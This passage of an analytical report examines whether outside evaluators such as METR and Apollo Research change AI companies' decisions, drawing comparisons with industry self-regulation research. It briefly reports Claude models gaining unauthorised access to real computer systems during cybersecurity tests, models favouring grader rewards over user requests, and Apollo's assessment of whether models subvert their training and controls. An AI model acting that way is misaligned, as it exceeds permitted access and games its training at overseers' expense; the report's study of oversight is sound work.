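OpenAI similarly held back Astra in August after preliminary tests suggested the model might reach the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The article doesn't mention an outside partner. The framework seems to have influenced the timing, which reflects well on it but isn't evidence for or against OpenAI's evaluators.

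It is harder to judge whether METR influenced the schedule for Anthropic's next model. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of the model's main training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. METR had published its criticism of Anthropic's evidence on alignment and safeguards the month before. Both the timing and the overlap in subject are consistent with METR having had some influence.

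But Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A critical report isn't an incident, so his statement doesn't rule out METR's influence, but it doesn't support it either. Anthropic could have reached the same decision because of its own staff's concerns or the wider public debate about slowing down, so the timing is only weak evidence that METR's report led to the delay. If Anthropic published a list of what it did during the six weeks, readers could check how many of the improvements answered METR's specific criticisms.

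### Whether an evaluation has ever stopped a model

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, has argued that outside evaluations have never made a company do anything. As far as he knew, none had ever led to a model being blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. His claim needs a separate answer for each of those three outcomes.

Alfour's claim about "constrained" is too strong if safeguards count as constraints. OpenAI tightened the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while the UK institute was testing them, and it attributed particular changes to the institute's reports. The released products therefore refused more requests than they otherwise would have. Alfour probably meant something stronger, such as a company limiting who may use a model. The preview of GPT-5.6 was restricted in this way, but because the government wanted to test the model, not because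 of a bad result.

GPT-5.6 is again the closest case, this time for "postponed". Its general release came about two weeks after the restricted preview began, and CAISI tested the model in between. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes the launch as postponed while officials reviewed possible security risks. GPT-5.6 refutes the claim if a delay to allow an evaluation counts, but not if the delay has to result from an evaluator's bad finding.

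An outside finding can take a leading model off the market, as one did with Fable 5 for more than two weeks. However, Alfour's claim about models being "blocked" concerned models before deployment, and Fable 5 was already on sale. Amazon is also a business partner of Anthropic's, not an organisation whose job is to evaluate its models. The evaluators who tested Fable 5 before its launch didn't stop its release. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 didn't stop that model's release either, because Anthropic released a later version.

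Companies have also released models despite bad findings. Callahan (2026) wrote in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6* that OpenAI released the model even though the UK institute had found jailbreaks that worked across many requests. OpenAI states in the system card that it reproduces, repairs and retests reported jailbreaks, so the finding may still have led to fixes.

None of these cases shows a company postponing or cancelling a model's first release because an outside evaluator had found a fault, so the narrow version of Alfour's claim stands, at least on the public record. A company could have made such a decision in private, since it doesn't have to explain moving a date it never announced. A company that wants to refute the claim could publish its original launch plan, the evaluator's dated report and the decision to postpone. The broader version, that evaluations have never forced anything,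 no longer holds after the summer of 2026.

The table orders the cases roughly by the size of the largest effect. Its third column shows how strongly the evidence ties that effect to an outside partner's work.

| Case | Largest effect | Link to an outside partner | Main rival explanation or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, 2025 | No visible response | No formal partnership | xAI may have repaired the fault without replying |
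| Review of gpt-oss, 2025 | Changed experiments | Strong | No sign that the release decision changed |
| Apollo and Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Fix before release | Weak | Anthropic's own testers had seen the behaviour |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fix within one business day | Strong | OpenAI might have found the flaws later |
| UK institute and OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | Several fixes, with retests | Strong for specific faults | Other testers worked on the same safeguards |
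| UK institute and GPT-5.5, 2026 | Fix the institute couldn't verify | Fairly strong | The repair may not have fully worked |
| Both institutes and Anthropic's filters, 2025 | New safeguard | Fairly strong | The causal claim is Anthropic's own |
| METR, Redwood and OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Wider safeguard | Moderate | OpenAI was already responding to an incident |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Condition on release | None shown | Anthropic's own judgment, or limited computing power |
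| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Condition on release and short delay | Strong for the government, weak for any finding | Officials were concerned about its abilities |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Delay | None shown | OpenAI's own tests |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Delay to training | Weak | Anthropic's own concerns, or public debate |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Suspension after release and new filter | Strong, through a government order | Political conflict may have contributed |

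## Comparing promises with conduct over time

A company's record over several years is harder to fake than a single repair. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but that shows only how it handled those flaws. A company can choose which repairs to publicise, and even a careless company sometimes does the right thing.

Suppose a company promises that an outside evaluator will test every major model before launch. A company that takes the promise seriously might keep it for 90% of launches, and one that made it for publicity might keep it for 50%, when testing happens to be convenient. One launch with testing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which moves a reader from 50% to 64%. Four such launches in a row give 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, which moves the reader to 91%. A launch without testing has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Three kept promises and one broken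 one therefore leave the reader at 54%, almost back at the start. (The multiplication treats the launches as independent, which is too generous if one contract covered them all.)

There are too few leading AI companies for a large statistical study comparing companies' promises with their conduct. Researchers have done such studies on pollution, where companies have made public promises for decades and some governments collect data on their emissions.

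### Members and non-members

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades.

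King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemical counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless one. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect given its size and line of business.

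Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

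Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Many members could therefore have pointed to large, real reductions since joining, and readers would naturally have credited the programme. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't deserve the credit.

The same comparison is useful for AI. If a company's safeguards take twice as long to break as they did last year, but the safeguards of companies with fewer partners improved just as much, its partners deserve little credit. A reader could compare how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak, how many days the company takes to repair a reported fault, or how many launches had a testing window of at least 20 working days. With only a handful of companies, this gives a rough impression rather than a statistical result, but it is still better than counting partnerships,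 pledges or signatures on an accord, which, like the Responsible Care codes, record effort but not results.

King and Lenox also warn that companies with poor records may join a programme to hide among better ones. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which twice gave the government regulator its assessments of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge the companies.

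Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care improve. He adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

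### What a company leaves out

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad news, so that the company looks better than it is. It cites a study by Kim and Lyon of American electric utilities that reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions under a voluntary scheme between 1995 and 2003. The scheme let companies report only their successful projects. The participants' total emissions rose over that period, while those of other utilities fell.

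*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured selective disclosure in 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel explains the method using a railway company that causes 27 kinds of environmental damage and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the estimated harm, because the company left out some of the worst pollutants. Its selective disclosure score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that discloses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that mainly discloses its worst figures gets a negative score.

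The companies that did the most environmental damage disclosed less selectively than others. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in damage was associated with a score nearly half a standard deviation lower. The researchers think this is because heavy polluters attract more scrutiny and have more to fear from getting caught. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and better protection of civil liberties, though neither had a clear effect on companies in general. Companies with shares on a foreign stock exchange, which often means stricter reporting rules, also disclosed less selectively, with an average score of −0.106 compared with −0.051 for the rest.

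These are correlations, so they don't prove that scrutiny caused the honesty. A company that stays silent also gets full marks, so the score measures misleading disclosure rather than openness.

A reader can make a similar calculation for an AI company. Suppose its risk policy lists ten kinds of risk and its system card describes outside tests of eight, or 80% of them. If the reader thinks the two untested risks, such as theft of the model and misbehaviour by internal agents, make up 45% of the total danger, the tests cover only 55% of the danger, and the score is 0.80 minus 0.55, or 0.25. A reader who thinks the two make up only 20% of the danger would get a score of 0. Marquis and Toffel could use published estimates of the cost of each pollutant, but nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the weights are a matter of judgment. The calculation is still useful because the reader has to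 name the omissions and decide how much they matter. If the same serious risk is missing from one system card after another, lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Why exposure can make companies quieter

Lyon and Maxwell use a mathematical model to show why attacking every instance of selective disclosure can backfire, even if such disclosure is misleading.

In the model, a company has two projects and knows that one succeeded and the other failed. It can publish both results, only the success, or nothing. An activist sometimes investigates companies that publish only good news and punishes those that hid a failure, but leaves silent companies alone. If the expected penalty exceeds the most a company could gain by hiding the failure, every company will publish either both results or nothing.

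The choice depends on the probability *r* that any given project succeeds, which outsiders know, and the probability *θ* that the company has learned how a given project turned out. The company publishes both results if *r* is below 1 / (2 − *θ*) and says nothing if *r* is above it.

If *θ* is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. A company with an *r* of 0.5 publishes both results, because outsiders expect little of it and the success helps its image more than the failure hurts it. A company with an *r* of 0.8 stays silent, because outsiders already expected the success and publishing it would help less than publishing the failure would hurt. Its silence is also believable, because it might not know its results. If *θ* rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and both companies publish everything, because outsiders assume that silence means bad news when they know a company measures its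 own performance well.

This result is theoretical and assumes that companies never lie and that activists follow a fixed rule. But Lyon and Maxwell cite some supporting data, such as a finding that companies in environmentally sensitive industries responded to shareholder pressure by disclosing more about their carbon emissions.

If the model holds for AI companies, those with the best reputations may be the most tempted to withhold mixed results. Critics can reduce the temptation by judging silence at least as harshly as incomplete disclosure. If a company that publishes a flawed 200-page system card gets a week of bad press, and one that publishes nothing gets none, the first company will learn to publish less. Readers can look for signs of withholding by comparing a company's successive system cards. If the company gives the dates of outside testing and the evaluator's main criticisms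 in one card, but in the next says only that "external experts" took part, it should explain the change.

The effect of *θ* is also a reason to ask what a company measures internally. A company that keeps a dated log of every outside finding can't plausibly claim later that it doesn't know how many it acted on.

### Promises that companies keep to no effect

Organisation researchers use the term *decoupling* for a gap between the policies an organisation adopts and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling and argue that the common definition misses a second kind, means–ends decoupling, which they consider more widespread and more consequential. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

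An AI company that promises outside testing before every launch and then releases a model without it is showing policy–practice decoupling, which a journalist can often detect by comparing dates. Means–ends decoupling is harder to see. A company could keep the same promise for three years while the worst risks came from internal models it never launched. The testing would then have missed the kind of model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

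A reader therefore needs to ask both whether the company kept its promise and whether keeping it would prevent the harm in question. Following the Responsible Care codes probably would not have prevented the harm at many companies, since a member could follow them without reducing its most toxic emissions.

Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them in constant reform and divert resources from their main goals. An AI company might show the same effects if it kept adding safety committees and rewriting its risk policy while repairs took as long as ever. But frequent rewriting is weak evidence by itself, because AI changes so quickly that a policy left alone for two years might be worse.

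### When a partner leaves

Partners sometimes leave a partnership because they judge it ineffective. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit, in 2016 to discuss the responsible use of AI. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofits and rights groups. That October, the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and that civil society had a shrinking role in the group.

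Access Now gave another reason for leaving in its letter: it wanted to ban facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and the Partnership had taken no position on this. A genuine partnership might also have declined to adopt Access Now's policy.

The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the group had run programmes for only two years. Lyons said some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their membership, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect faked videos, though that isn't much of a change in conduct. Lyons also cited work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders couldn't check this work.

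In June of that year, two member companies, Amazon and Microsoft, announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police. The announcements came during huge protests in the United States, which are a much more likely cause than the Partnership's discussions.

One resignation is weak evidence, especially when the partner also disagreed about policy. Several departures for the same reason would be much stronger evidence. A reader can look for former partners by comparing names in a company's older and newer system cards, then ask each one why it left. A contract that forbids a former partner to answer is also informative.

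### The record on voluntary promises

Readers can check whether an AI company kept a promise only if the company could have broken it. Charnock and colleagues collected the wording on outside evaluation in three companies' safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Since each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, almost any conduct is compatible with these promises. The table compares them with what happened.

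| Company | Condition in its policy | What happened | Did the company break this promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "as appropriate" | It released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo Research had too little time for a formal assessment | No. Other outsiders tested the model |
| OpenAI | "when available and feasible" | An internal prototype was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face | No. The policy doesn't promise outside tests of every internal model |
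| Google DeepMind | "as appropriate" | The UK institute reportedly received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its first release | No, though critics said Google broke separate promises made in Seoul |

None of the three broke its promise as written, but a reader of the policy might have expected outside testing to prevent each event. A promise is much more useful if it specifies which models it covers, how many days the evaluator gets and what the company will publish if it misses the target.

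The most direct study of whether companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023, including internal and external testing of their systems before release. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

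The researchers scored only what companies had made public, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything would get no credit. That probably explains some of the zeros for security, where companies have good reasons for secrecy. But the companies made their commitments publicly, so it is reasonable to expect public evidence that they kept them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies on their safety practices. Its summer 2025 AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first of seven companies, with only a C+. Only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute favours strict regulation, so readers may want to give the evidence for each grade more weight than the grade itself.

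Both assessments predate the embedded programmes of late 2026, and neither measured whether an outside partner had changed a decision. They are most useful for finding companies that don't do even the minimum. A company with a high score discloses and does more than its competitors, but its partnerships may still have little influence.

### Whether honest evaluation can serve as cover

Even a company that keeps all its promises might benefit from outside evaluation in a way that makes the public less safe. Gabriel Alfour made this argument about the whole field, though his claim that no evaluation had ever stopped a model is now partly out of date.

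He argues that outside evaluation shifts the burden of proof away from the company. Leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he thinks a company should have to prove that its research is safe before it continues. Under outside evaluation, the company may continue unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, and charities or taxpayers often pay for that work. The UK institute itself says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe.

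A company's rule for releasing a model can matter more than the quality of the test. In the earlier example, a good evaluator's clean report lowered the estimated risk of a serious fault from 30% to 8%. Given that same report, a company whose rule is "release unless someone finds a fault" releases the model, while a company whose rule is "release only if the risk is below 1%" has to keep working on it.

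Alfour's other main charge is that evaluation displaces regulation. He points out that Apollo Research's published account of how its work would help assumed that laws would require independent audits and action after worrying results. Without such laws, he argues, the money and talent spent on evaluation would do more good in campaigns to pass them. He also thinks people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the risk isn't urgent. METR's conclusion that current risks are low could similarly reassure officials who miss its main reason, that the models aren't yet capable enough.

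Critics of this argument reply that the burden of proof already lay with the public. In most countries a company may sell a new product until lawmakers decide otherwise, and persuading them takes evidence, which evaluators produce. Evaluators also develop the tests and train the staff that a law would need, and lawmakers find it easier to require something that already exists. One critic compares this with American drug regulation, which took decades to build. Manufacturers have had to show since 1938 that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 that they work.

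The drug comparison supports both sides. The regulator's existing expertise made the stricter rules workable, but it took deaths and birth defects from two medicines to get them passed. Evaluators may not have been the main cause of recent AI legislation either. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the growing calls for better oversight to a series of breaches by AI agents.

Voluntary testing also doesn't seem to have satisfied the public. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86% of Americans wanted compulsory independent safety standards even if AI developed more slowly. They share part of Alfour's worry, warning that once people get used to evaluation on the companies' terms, it will serve the companies more than everyone else.

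Alfour's premise that no law requires independent audits is no longer true, because Illinois now has such a law. His point about what follows a bad result is stronger, because American law still rarely specifies what a company must do after an evaluator finds something alarming. His argument therefore gives evaluators a good reason to support binding rules, but a weaker reason to stop evaluating. If they stopped, fewer people would be able to carry out the first compulsory audits.

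A company is using its safety partnerships as cover if it tells lawmakers that a bill is unnecessary because it already works with independent evaluators, even if those evaluators do good work. If it instead supports a law requiring the same tests of every company, including itself, it agrees to give up the freedom to end them later. Readers can check a company's stance in its submissions on bills, its lobbying records and the positions of the trade groups it funds.

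### Duties that bind

The garment industry provides an example of binding outside inspection. Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally enforceable contract that eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their reports, and the factories had to make the repairs. The brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

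If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to arbitration. They brought two cases, and in early 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. The Accord specified in advance who would act on a bad report and what would happen if they didn't. The audits at Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza carried no such consequences.

In 2020 the work in Bangladesh passed to a council run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions. The brands and unions signed an international version of the contract in 2021 and another in 2023, which runs for three years with a renewal for three more. No AI company has signed anything similar. A large customer, such as a bank or a health service, could try to push for a similar agreement by refusing to buy a model unless an independent evaluator has published a report on it and the company has fixed the serious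 faults.

The European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to use independent external evaluators, is closer to a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act lets the European Commission fine a company or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers over general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2026.

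The requirement has two exceptions. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception supports the case for building up the field of outside evaluators, because it makes a shortage of them a legal excuse for not using one. When a European signatory releases a model without outside evaluation, a reader can ask which exception it relied on and how it advertised for evaluators.

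Illinois' SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires yearly audits from 2028 to check compliance with one section of the law. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, that section requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company has described its use of evaluators without judging whether that use is adequate. This allows means–ends decoupling, and the first audit reports will show how much of it occurs.

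Federal testing of AI models in the United States remains voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets the government ask developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for which models are covered and judges whether a model has reached it, with no outside check.

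| Arrangement | Can a company opt out? | What follows a bad result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord and its successors | Yes, but signatories are bound | Repairs, loss of orders, arbitration | In its 2023 version |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | The Commission can order changes, withdrawal or fines | Powers due since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, if it is a large developer | Depends on enforcement, which is untested | Law, with audits from 2028 |
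| US executive order | Yes | No automatic consequence for the developer | In force, voluntary |

In 2028, Illinois law will require every large developer to hire an auditor, so hiring one there will not be evidence of good faith. Hiring one in 2027 on the same terms, and publishing the result, would still be voluntary. Once the requirement applies, readers will learn more from what companies do beyond the legal minimum, such as giving the auditor more access than the statute demands or committing in advance to act on the findings.

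## Two embedded programmes judged by the same checks

Readers can apply all the checks to two voluntary programmes from autumn 2026. METR has had six people inside Anthropic since October, and Apollo Research agreed in November to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Both programmes were still new in early December, so any verdict on them is provisional.

### What the two chief executives promised

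Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei called on every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors have legal powers and answer to the state, while Anthropic can end its programme at any time.

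Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September in response to Anthropic's. NPR reported that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Neither phrase is precise, but Anthropic gave a fuller description on 18 September, when it announced its deal with Accenture. Evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. That description is a fair standard for judging both companies.

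### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to get employee-like access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has given them company hardware and workspace. This is close to the parity Charnock and colleagues recommend.

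Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported the lack of a veto. METR's October review of the company's risk report was still subject to older terms, which included a veto. Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

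### Limits and complaints at Anthropic

Most of the public information about METR's access comes from Anthropic, and press accounts largely repeat what Anthropic said. Apollo itself described the restrictions it faced at OpenAI. A company's description of the access it grants is weaker evidence than the evaluator's, so a list from METR of what it requested and what Anthropic refused would be more convincing than the October announcement.

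The redaction right may also be broader than it sounds. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up and noted at the top that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, which covers almost everything an insider learns. The report's heavy redactions are weak evidence about the new terms, because the project began before the embedded programme and may have run under older terms. But Anthropic could have applied the narrower right early.

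The same project shows why private access matters. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the factor below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. The public learned this only because METR had read both versions and Anthropic let it discuss the difference.

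Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face, but it gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Amodei promised employee-like access for "a team", so giving it to METR's six people satisfies the wording of his promise. But in September Anthropic presented the Accenture deal as an important step towards the same pledge. If Accenture's evaluators are on these lesser terms, they won't have the access that Anthropic described when it announced the deal.

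Anthropic's October announcement also gives criteria for a good evaluator. One is independence, which includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it. Accenture does not meet this criterion well. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. METR runs on donations, though AI companies also give it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

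METR's personal ties to the companies are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under accountants' independence rules, and that may well be right. But METR's autumn reports criticised Anthropic on important points, so these ties haven't stopped it from publishing bad news.

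Anthropic has also interrupted outside testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside organisation mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused all external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and "briefly" paused its internal ones. It later resumed the external evaluations on condition that testers followed new rules, such as checking that their test environment is sealed.

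The pause was reasonable, since Anthropic had a specific reason for it and also paused its own staff, though perhaps for less time. It still shows how quickly a company can suspend voluntary access. Anthropic also said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents. That review would be a good test of Amodei's promise that embedded evaluators would report incidents, especially if METR examines the company's own decisions as well as the outside testers' mistakes.

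### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's task is to find out whether models try to *subvert*, or secretly work against, the training and controls meant to keep them in line. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
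2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These four claims are a strength of the programme because Apollo could find any of them to be false. Cotra complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders can clearly verify or falsify. The four claims also set a minimum for access, because each needs different evidence. For instance, an evaluator can't judge the third claim without records of how OpenAI's staff use the models, however many training records it reads.

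For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised to provide Apollo with selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems. It also promised researchers who could provide context, and computing power for independent tests. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what is rewarded during training and one on the other three claims.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it called its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

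Apollo must meet an extra condition to publish information from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that a monitor had been off.

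Such a rule makes sense because an engineer may be mistaken. A formal statement also commits OpenAI more firmly than a casual remark, because a false one would be hard to explain away later. But the rule works badly with OpenAI's list of pre-approved employees. When someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, OpenAI could learn who wanted to talk and then decide whether to confirm what that person said.

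Apollo should be able to take a disagreement to OpenAI's board. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover disputes, and Transluce can take one to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. If Apollo's agreement works the same way, the directors will at least see evidence that OpenAI keeps from the public.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a test of GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage, and Apollo and OpenAI have jointly studied OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Apollo may therefore be assessing techniques that it helped to test, alongside people it has worked with. However, one of the joint projects found that as a certain kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favour what the automated grader rewards over what users ask for. The researchers published this finding even though it was unflattering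 to OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Altman's pledge and the November terms

The terms fall short of employee-like access as Anthropic described it. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking whether they are on a list and can read at least some internal messages, whereas none of OpenAI's assessors can read its Slack. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires employee-equivalent access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms missed its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

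OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company that has made both a strong promise and a weak one can cite the weak one to claim it is keeping its commitments.

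OpenAI's terms have still improved a lot since June, when METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November terms, METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to date and set its own priorities within that run. However, the programme is worse than what Altman promised.

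### The December dispute

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

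The two accounts may be compatible. Chen referred to *initial* access, so OpenAI may have planned to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. But in November OpenAI had promised "models" and "checkpoints", in the plural, for the first stage alone. If Meinke described the offer correctly, it was narrower than the one OpenAI had published.

Access to one part of one model's training might be enough to test whether that part rewarded subversion, but it couldn't support a general statement about OpenAI's training and would reveal almost nothing about internal use. The research group Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, writing that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale also thought the access was less than OpenAI had announced, and that OpenAI had announced less than Altman had promised.

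Apollo had an interest in making the dispute public, because public pressure might win it more access. Chen's irritation is therefore understandable, but it doesn't resolve Meinke's complaint. OpenAI could address the complaint by publishing the agreed scope and a dated list of what Apollo has received. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, instead told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which doesn't show who is right.

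Apollo's willingness to complain is a good sign about Apollo and about the clause that lets it describe the limits on its work. If OpenAI now broadens Apollo's access, Apollo will have won a change before publishing any findings, though only to the terms of its own work.

### The completed checks

The table applies the six checks to both programmes as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Check | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
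|---|---|---|
| Access | Favourable. Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, though mainly by Anthropic's account | Unfavourable. Selected material and pre-approved employees, and Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the scope further |
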